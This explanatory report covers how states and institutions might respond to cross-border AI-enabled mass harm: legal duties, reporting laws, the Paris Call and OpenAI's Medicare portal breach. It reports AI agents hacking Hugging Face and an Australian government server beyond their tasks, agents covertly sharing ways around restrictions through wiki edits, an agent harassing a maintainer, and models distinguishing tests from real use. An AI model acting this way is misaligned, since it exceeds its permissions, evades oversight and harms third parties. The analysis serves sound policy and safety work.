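# International response to AI-enabled mass harm that crosses borders

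## What cross-border AI-enabled mass harm is, and who might respond

AI-enabled mass harm is very large-scale death, injury, loss of essential services or economic loss to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. It becomes an international problem when it reaches more than one country. Examples would include a cyberattack by AI agents on hospitals in ten countries, or an epidemic from a pathogen built with a chatbot's help. No treaty defines the term, and no international body is responsible for coordinating a response. Countries would have to rely on institutions they built for wars, epidemics, nuclear accidents and computer intrusions, together with a few new laws that require AI companies to report serious failures.

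Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its operators did not authorise and they cannot readily stop it. Concern centres on frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models) and AI agents (programs that use such a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision).

### Incidents, near misses, emergencies and crises

Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual harm from potential harm. On the actual side stands the AI incident. In the wording of the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an article that presents the definitions, this is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to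 one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to cases where a person did the damage and the AI system only helped. The definition also sets no minimum scale of harm, so one wrongly refused benefit claim and a regional blackout can both be AI incidents. This is why the OECD adds two categories for more severe harm, the serious AI incident and the AI disaster.

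An AI hazard is an event that could lead to an incident. According to techUK, the British technology trade association, the OECD defines a serious AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. A near miss is a narrower category in which something went wrong but serious harm did not follow. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm that occurred rated 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the tokens.

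Mass harm in the sense used above begins at around the thresholds in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, and has no upper limit. SB 53 has the firmest numbers: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The European Union's AI Act has no such minimum, and one death can make an incident serious. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses three coarse levels for planning: systemic or national, global catastrophic, and existential.

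Experts also disagree about which events belong in the category. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London, records disputes over whether to count near misses, deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, and diffuse effects such as rapid job losses. A response to mass harm has to cover misuse, since some of the worst scenarios involve a model doing exactly what a malicious user asked. Job losses from automation that works normally are a different problem, and emergency measures are poorly suited to it.

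Urgency needs its own terms because it does not always match severity. Gomez and colleagues report that Nguyen, in a 2025 explainer for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, distinguished between AI incidents, emergencies and crises and proposed crisis preparedness as an aim of governance. An emergency, in the ordinary sense, is an incident that requires action faster than normal procedures allow. The Future Society uses "crisis" for harm that has cascaded through a whole society. The theft of a dangerous model is an emergency even before anyone has been hurt, while a chatbot that slowly damages its users' health may do more harm in total but still leave regulators months to act.

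### How the harm could come about

The clearest cross-border case involves deliberate misuse. A state-sponsored group linked to China, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Gomez and colleagues report no physical damage, but an intruder who can read the systems of a power grid or a water company is closer to being able to sabotage them.

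There is much less evidence from real events for biological weapons. Indian authorities broke up an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans. Nobody has confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already had a grounding in toxicology, so Gomez and colleagues discarded the case when they tested whether it called for an international response. Laboratory testing gives a stronger reason for concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though this does not show that the models would do so.

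Harm can also occur without a malicious user. In one case that Gomez and colleagues collected, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares two larger incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents had no approved way to communicate but found a way to do so. In one, agents that were supposed only to read the internet made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German-language wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. In the other, which began as a test of hacking skills, about 700 agents broke into an outside company, the AI platform Hugging Face. Simon worked from published accounts and repeats the investigators' caution that their automated analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated. This uncertainty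 does not affect the finding that the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Harm can also build up in small amounts across a very large population. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This does not show that the chatbot caused these conditions, and Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell, for any single conversation, whether the harm would have happened without the AI. They call such problems "standing conditions", meaning that the harm is continuous, with no clear beginning and no single event to investigate. The sexualised images that users made with the Grok chatbot are another example of harms that are limited individually but severe in aggregate.

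### What has happened so far, and what has not

AI systems have already helped a state-linked group spy on several countries at once, and in 2026 AI agents broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack. Those breaches, one of which involved a Medicare portal, crossed borders but did not cause mass casualties. Gomez and colleagues cite reports of hospitalisations and deaths after conversations with chatbots, though these are scattered cases across several providers.

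As of September 2026, there is no public record of a single event in which misuse, malfunction or loss of control of an AI system led to mass deaths, or to a long loss of essential services, in several countries. However, the Israeli military reportedly used two AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify targets. Gomez and colleagues put the case outside their framework for deciding which incidents need an international response, because existing AI rules exempt military uses. The exclusion is therefore not a judgment about how grave the harm was. Someone who regards such targeting as misuse could reasonably say that AI has already contributed to mass harm.

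The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest international assessment of the severe risks that remain ahead. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks, such as effects on labour markets and human autonomy. They judge that some of these risks are already causing documented harm, while others remain uncertain and could be severe. They found growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. They also found that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

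Bengio and colleagues call the resulting situation an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Their assessment appeared in February 2026, before the two OpenAI incidents. Those incidents strengthen the case that agents can do damage outside their instructions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such damage could be catastrophic.

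### Why a response is hard

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to bring down a hospital network in Kenya. The attacker is in a second country, the model comes from a company in a third, and it runs on rented computers in a fourth. Kenya has the victims and the most pressing reason to act, but it has no direct authority over the model, the computers or the attacker. The Future Society notes that this split is a normal result of how companies build and sell AI, and that incidents can fall into the gaps between jurisdictions.

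The evidence is scattered too, and most of it is in private hands. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argued in March 2026 that corporations, rather than states, increasingly control access to frontier models and the most advanced computing power. A developer can see that someone asked its model for help with a weapon but not what happened afterwards, while a health ministry sees the patients but has no access to the logs. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry", and add that the developers, who hold the early warning signs, have the least institutional incentive to report them. Confidentiality clauses also usually stop the firm that built a model and the firm that deployed it from seeing each other's data.

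AI-enabled harm could also spread across borders within hours. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which had nothing to do with AI, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks in many countries that quickly. An AI failure could spread in a similar way. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, warns that failures of advanced models could widely disrupt essential services and infrastructure networks. At first, such a failure might look like any other outage, and officials could spend the most useful hours working out whether AI was involved. Diplomacy normally begins with establishing the facts and moves more slowly than these failures could spread.

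Mengesha and colleagues suggest a simple test of a government's readiness, which is to ask what would happen if an unreleased frontier model copied itself onto rented cloud computers today. Who would notice? Which agency would be responsible, whom would it consult, and what legal power would let it order a shutdown? The researchers then listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis and began rating them against four kinds of scenario: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-assisted cyberattack.

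The researchers provisionally found that existing institutions could improvise part of the response to a biological or cyber event, but much less of the response to a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities they rated were indispensable, so lacking any one of those could defeat the whole effort. Joint international action ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only abilities that could decisively stop the chain of harm, containing the deployed system came first, at 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions fell to 4%.

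These figures deserve little weight as measurements because the team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice, and calls its ranking tentative. The distinction behind them is still useful, because governments can coordinate very well without having anyone who can switch the system off.

### Who might respond, and in what order

The bodies most likely to matter are these:

- The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and can take decisions that bind all UN member states.
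- The World Health Organization (WHO) receives outbreak warnings from governments and can declare a public health emergency of international concern, its formal finding that a health event needs a coordinated international response.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passes on warnings of nuclear accidents and helps to arrange assistance.
- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical facilities and investigates alleged chemical attacks.
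- The European Union has binding AI law for its 27 member states, including duties on companies to report serious incidents.
- Incident response teams handle computer security incidents for a country, a sector or an organisation, and exchange technical warnings with their counterparts abroad.
- AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, and several of them cooperate in an international network.

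States created the Security Council, the WHO, the IAEA and the OPCW to deal with other dangers, so these bodies would usually become involved in an AI event because of its effects. This can work quite well. The WHO's notification rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, so they would still cover a dangerous epidemic if AI were involved. It is less clear who would respond to a model that spreads through data centres in several countries but has not yet made anyone ill or released anything toxic. The AI safety institutes have much of the relevant expertise, but The Future Society points out that governments designed them to give technical support and gave them no enforcement powers. Regulators with those powers often lack the technical staff to use them well.

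Some governments have begun to plan for domestic AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for China to set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. An international response needs the same functions, connected across governments.

States begin by taking reasonable steps to prevent activity on their territory from seriously harming others. If prevention fails, a company or another witness reports the incident to a government. Officials there warn other governments and try to find the cause. Someone with control over the system or its computers has to stop the harm, while states decide whether to act collectively and through which body. The affected countries then need help, and the question of who pays has to be settled. In a real emergency, several of these steps would overlap.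 A government may have to warn its neighbours before it knows the cause, and a company may have to shut down a model before anyone has agreed how serious the incident is.

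## Preventing harm from reaching other countries

International law has long required states to take reasonable steps to prevent serious cross-border harm from their territory. Lawyers call this requirement due diligence or, in environmental law, the no-harm rule. Courts and tribunals developed it in disputes over factory fumes and naval mines, but no international court has yet applied it to an AI model.

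### Where the duty comes from

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. Canada had to pay even though a private company ran the smelter, and the tribunal set operating rules to limit the fumes. Canada had agreed beforehand to compensate for proven damage, which weakens this famous award as a precedent.

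In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, never established who had laid the mines, but its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment held Albania responsible. The judges reasoned that Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and that it had warned nobody. They said every state has a general obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

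The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned these principles into draft articles in 2001. They cover lawful activities, such as running a chemical plant, that carry a risk of significant harm across a border. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. It should require companies to get authorisation first, base its decision on a risk assessment, and notify and consult the states that might be harmed. The Commission counted even a small chance of disastrous harm as enough risk for the articles to apply. This matters for AI because many of the worst scenarios are improbable, or their likelihood is very hard to estimate.

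States have never made the 2001 articles into a treaty, so the articles bind governments only where they reflect customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider themselves legally bound.

### What a state has to do

Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state can comply with it even if the harm still happens. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, the ICJ held that the Genocide Convention required Serbia to use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide, but did not require it to succeed. A duty of result would make a government liable for every attack that got past its safeguards, and few governments would accept that for a technology with hundreds of millions of users.

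How much a state must do depends mainly on what it knows and what it can do. It must act on dangers it knows about and, many lawyers think, on those it should have known about. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges said that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but they accepted that the victim state may rely on circumstantial evidence because it cannot search the other state's files.

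A country's duty depends on its capacity, so a small country with one rented data centre and no AI specialists owes less than one with a large AI industry and a well-staffed safety institute. But a government cannot use its own failure to pass laws as an excuse. In its commentary on the 2001 articles, the Commission expected every government to maintain a minimum of vigilance, infrastructure and monitoring.

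Which measures are reasonable depends on the danger. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the standard can rise as scientific knowledge improves, and that riskier activities require more care. Precautions that were adequate for a chatbot in 2023 may therefore not be enough for an agent that can break into networks by itself.

### An example: a model that helps attack power grids

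Suppose a government's AI safety institute tests a developer's new model and finds that it can map a power grid's control network and write working code to shut the grid down. The developer plans to sell access worldwide. A criminal group in another country could rent the model and use it to black out Kenya.

The rule must first apply to this case. The developer works in the host state and runs the model on computers there, so the host has authority over both the developer and the computers. The host's connection to the attack is weaker if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical values that anyone with suitable computers can use to run it, because the attack could then take place entirely on computers elsewhere. The possible harm is clearly serious enough, since a long blackout would shut down water pumps and hospitals.

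The host also knows about the danger, since its own institute produced the test results. If the company alone had run the tests, Kenya would have to argue that the host should have known, perhaps because the company had published warnings or other models of similar ability had already helped attackers. A host that avoids asking its developers questions would have a poor excuse if the standard includes what a state should have known, but it might escape responsibility if the standard requires actual knowledge.

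The host state's capacity also matters. A rich state can hire engineers and pass a law that lets it delay or restrict a release. If it has never passed such a law, Kenya can argue that the omission is itself a failure of diligence.

The difficult part is deciding which measures are reasonable. The host could require the developer to test the model before release and train it to refuse requests for attacks. It could also require the developer to check the identity of customers who want advanced security functions, monitor for abuse, cut off abusers quickly and protect the weights from theft. Grid operators could get early access to find and repair their own weaknesses. A ban would go further than due diligence normally requires, because the same model can help defenders. It becomes easier to justify if the institute finds that attackers can easily bypass the safeguards.

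If the group succeeds anyway and half of Kenya loses electricity for a week, a host that had imposed and enforced those measures would have a strong defence. Kenya would have a good claim if the host's officials had read the test results and still let the company release the model without safeguards. That claim would concern the host's own failure to act, so Kenya would not need to legally attribute the attack to the host by showing that it carried out or ordered it.

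Kenya's position before any blackout is much weaker. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and consult about a mill on a shared river, even though Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. But those duties came from a treaty on that river. No comparable treaty obliges a host state to consult Kenya before a developer releases a model.

### Where lawyers disagree

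Many governments and lawyers accept due diligence as a general principle but disagree about whether it binds states in cyberspace. In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts with digital technology. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Norway and Japan have since said that a binding duty applies to cyber operations. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that such a rule exists. The United States stated in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and sense of legal duty needed to make due diligence a general obligation.

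Sceptics point out that governments chose the word "should" deliberately, and that states seldom accuse one another of breaching such a duty. They also worry that a broad rule would push governments towards mass surveillance, or give victims legal grounds to retaliate against a country whose networks merely carried the attack. Supporters reply that the judges in *Corfu Channel* stated a principle about territory in general, so it applies to a new technology unless an exception is established.

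The supporters have the better argument on principle, but that gives Kenya little practical protection. Many of the leading frontier developers are American, so the rule requires the most of the US government, which denies being bound by it.

Even those who accept the rule disagree about when it starts to apply. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by independent experts, concludes that a state must act against cyber operations from its territory that have serious consequences for other states, but it largely rejects a general duty to take preventive measures in advance. On that reading, the host in the example could let the company release the model and would have to act only once it learned of a particular attack. The 2001 articles support an earlier duty, since their purpose is to reduce risk before an accident.

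However, those articles apply only to harm that results from the physical consequences of an activity. A blackout is physical, but a developer's lawyers could argue that it resulted from the attacker's crime, not the developer's lawful work. They could not argue this if an AI agent escaped the developer's control and shut down a grid on its own. The articles therefore fit an AI accident somewhat better than deliberate misuse.

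### Binding rules on weapons

The law is firmer for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. Article IV obliges each member to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the development, production or acquisition of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. This duty covers private citizens as well as government laboratories. The convention also covers toxins, so members must outlaw plots to make a weapon from ricin, whether or not the plotters use a chatbot.

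Security Council resolution 1540 extends the duties to states outside the weapons treaties, because it binds every UN member. The Council adopted it in 2004, after investigators exposed the network through which the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan sold weapons technology. States must not support non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against making or acquiring these weapons, and against helping or financing anyone who does. They must also control sensitive materials, equipment and technology, including their export.

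Neither instrument mentions AI. Both clearly cover a person who uses a model to build a weapon and a company that knowingly helps. It is less clear what they require of a developer that sells a general-purpose model and fails to stop one customer among millions from building a weapon with it. Such a developer is careless at most, and laws against accomplices normally require knowledge or intent. A government could read the duty to "prevent" as requiring safeguards on models that give real help with weapons, and it could add certain model weights to its lists of controlled technology, but neither text obliges it to take those particular steps.

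The existing rules also lack strong ways to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A Security Council committee monitors how states apply resolution 1540, but it relies heavily on governments' reports about themselves and cannot punish them. No equivalent treaty covers AI systems that escape control or attacks on power grids, so those cases depend mainly on the disputed general duty to prevent harm to other countries.

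### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies tried to fill part of this gap with political promises. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting, held partly by video, that ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agree that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone, and they call for quick results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The version Canada published, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), omits "verification" from that list, and no version describes how verification would work.

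The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), sets out who promised what. Developers committed themselves to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- support testing by qualified independent evaluators, where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- build mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use;
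- work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

Governments promised confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They also recognised that laws need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, described this recognition as a commitment to clarify liability, which is stronger than the wording governments signed.

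Governments, researchers and developers also agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on loss of control and on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They promised to work on information sharing and rapid alerts, but agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

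The shutdown promise is the most useful one for the power-grid example. It covers models that a company is still training or using internally, which customers and foreign regulators never see. But the words "within their control" exclude copies of published or stolen weights. The signatories acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards but promised nothing specific about it.

The companies also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment requires little of a developer whose home government has few such standards.

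The number of signatories rose during November. The Canadian list of 9 November has six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but has nine companies, because it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, Macron later told a UN summit in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

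OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists, but the US government is not. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting but the United States did not sign, and that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. No Chinese developer is on either list.

The Call contains no timetable or penalties. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué has neither, and the Argentine news site Diario Huarpe added in *Regulación de la IA* that no international authority could order a company to suspend a model. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks enforcement power.

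The signatories also set no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc pointed out. In this respect the Call is weaker than the commitments that leading AI companies made around the Seoul summit in 2024. Each company promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies chose their own thresholds, but outsiders could at least ask whether they had kept to them. The Paris Call is broader, since governments signed it too, and may lead to something firmer. Britain plans to give AI a prominent place in its G20 presidency in 2027.

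### Can other countries rely on the home states?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in Barbados that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, dpa-AFX reported. He called this extremely dangerous, but it also means that a few governments could protect almost everyone by regulating those companies. If one developer builds a good safeguard into its model, people in Kenya benefit without their government having to test anything.

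*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, drew on consultations with more than 200 experts. It concluded that systematic use of responsible practices within the AI community could prevent or reduce most of the risks it examined. However, it found that major companies are inconsistent in their efforts and unevenly transparent about how they manage risk. Smaller firms commonly said that harmful uses of their products were rarely a top priority. The study concluded that self-governance will not be enough.

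Boulanin and colleagues describe AI risk management as a collective action problem. A company that spends heavily on safeguards bears the cost itself, while the benefits spread to everyone, including competitors that spend less. Home governments are similarly tempted to do too little, because strict rules may slow down a valuable domestic industry and many of the people those rules protect live and vote in other countries.

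Those countries have few ways of checking what a home government does. The public repository that the Paris signatories promised would let Kenya read evaluation results, but only non-sensitive ones. The details that would show whether a safeguard against grid attacks works are likely to be sensitive, because they would also show attackers how to defeat it. Diario Huarpe reported that researchers want deep access so that they can audit models rigorously, that companies answer that too much openness exposes vulnerabilities, and that developers keep operational control of the checking for now. The companies' concern is valid, but a firm with poor results could also use it to avoid scrutiny.

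AI safety institutes could help by testing models confidentially and sharing their conclusions with trusted counterparts abroad. The Paris Call recognised that the institutes' international network could make results more comparable and accessible across regions. But Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. Different methods would make it harder for a third country to tell whether two reassuring results mean the same thing.

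Regulators of a large market can demand more than a published summary. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU and can evaluate the model, even if the company is American or Chinese. Macron has argued that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of access to markets. That would give developers a commercial reason to sign, but it would work best for rich blocs whose customers developers depend on. Kenya has much less bargaining power, and no market rule would protect it from a model that was stolen or escaped before going on sale.

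Prevention by home states is still the most valuable safeguard, because they are best placed to act before a model is released. But foreign governments may be unable to tell a careful home state from a negligent one until something goes wrong. The Paris signatories could reduce this problem by sharing sensitive test results, under strict confidentiality, with institutes from countries without frontier developers. The Call does not require them to share these results.

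## Reporting an incident to a government

The company that runs an AI system usually has the first evidence that something has gone wrong, and governments may not find out unless the company tells them. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents, and China has issued guidance on handling them. None of these rules requires a company to warn countries outside the jurisdiction that issued the rule.

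### Who must report, to whom and by when

The EU has two separate reporting duties. One covers high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as medical devices, recruitment and managing power networks. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they happened. In July 2026, the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, so this duty will probably have little effect before December 2027.

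The other duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats this as a separate obligation. The deadlines come from a Code of Practice that the European Commission (2025) published in July. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's binding duties, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026).

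In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In China, a national standards committee issued guidelines in September 2025 as recommendations for companies that offer generative AI services.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock | Do near misses count? | Must other countries hear of it? |
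|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to authorities where the incident occurred | 2 days for widespread infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident | No | National authorities must notify the Commission; no duty towards countries outside the EU |
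| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident | No duty towards countries outside the EU |
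| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | In part: a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk counts even if nobody is hurt | The state may inform the federal government; no duty to inform other countries |
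| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | In part | No duty |
| China, emergency response guidelines | Providers of generative AI services, to Chinese authorities | Binding deadlines come from separate cybersecurity rules and run in hours | The company discovers the incident | Companies should watch for early signs of trouble | No duty |

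Each of these reporting periods starts when a company learns something, so harm that nobody has noticed sets no deadline. The Code's period can start later than Article 73's because the developer must know that its own model played a part. If a developer reads about a blackout on Monday and discovers on Friday that an attacker used its model, the Code would give it until Sunday to report. However, the developer cannot wait for proof, because the Code also requires a report when the developer suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood".

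The two-day limit depends on whether a disruption is irreversible, which may be hard to tell in two days. The law firm Freshfields explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, a disruption is irreversible if reliable restoration would take a long time, for example because engineers must rebuild a power substation or a hospital has lost its patient records. A company that is still unsure when the two days run out should send an initial report.

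Both EU regimes let companies report an incident before they can fully explain it. The Code's initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities, while the analysis of root causes can follow later. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, notes that companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 also accepts an incomplete first report. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could hamper a later investigation. The authorities have seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

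China's guidelines are more like an emergency manual than a reporting law. They tell companies how to prepare for an emergency, detect it early, respond and recover. Zhang and colleagues describe ten categories of incident, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. The guidelines recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, which could reveal an incident sooner than any reporting deadline would. But Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well.

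### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

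The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, when it was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI did not notice it at the time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the company began an extensive review of past activity after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The review uncovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

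At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox intended for security tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and a weekend passed before they began to test whether the reported weakness was real. They confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email.

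According to press reports, the email came 84 days after the breach. The gap is 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. By the 84-day count, OpenAI learned of the breach after 54 days and told Australia 30 days later.

Only the 30 days between OpenAI learning of the breach and sending its email would count against the deadlines in the table. If those rules had covered the breach, New York's 72 hours would have run out on 14 August, the EU Code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach on 16 August, and the 15-day limits on 26 August. OpenAI's email came 27, 25 and 15 days after those dates. A 15-day limit counted from the breach itself would have expired on 3 July, more than five weeks before OpenAI knew of it. Even a company that met California's 24-hour deadline would have left Australia uninformed for 55 days after the breach.

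Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported him saying that the company had since learned it is better to inform people even with partial information. The EU's rules already accept incomplete first reports. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would examine why its systems had missed the breach.

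### Which laws would have applied

Probably none of the laws in the table obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. Article 73 did not apply, because the agent was an internal research tool rather than a high-risk product on the EU market, and the portal was in Australia. The RAISE Act had not taken effect. China's guidelines concern services offered in China.

SB 53 was in force and covered OpenAI, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, but in the public accounts the agent got around the Australian portal's restrictions and did not deceive OpenAI. Even if SB 53 had required a report, OpenAI would have sent it to California.

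The EU Code comes closest to requiring OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI has signed it, and the Code's definitions cover a developer's own use of its models, including versions with few or no safeguards. But OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious, since Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor". It could also argue that the EU was not entitled to a report about an Australian website. If the Code did apply, it required OpenAI to report to the EU but not to the Australian government.

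Australia had no suitable law of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that companies could decide whether to report an incident, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

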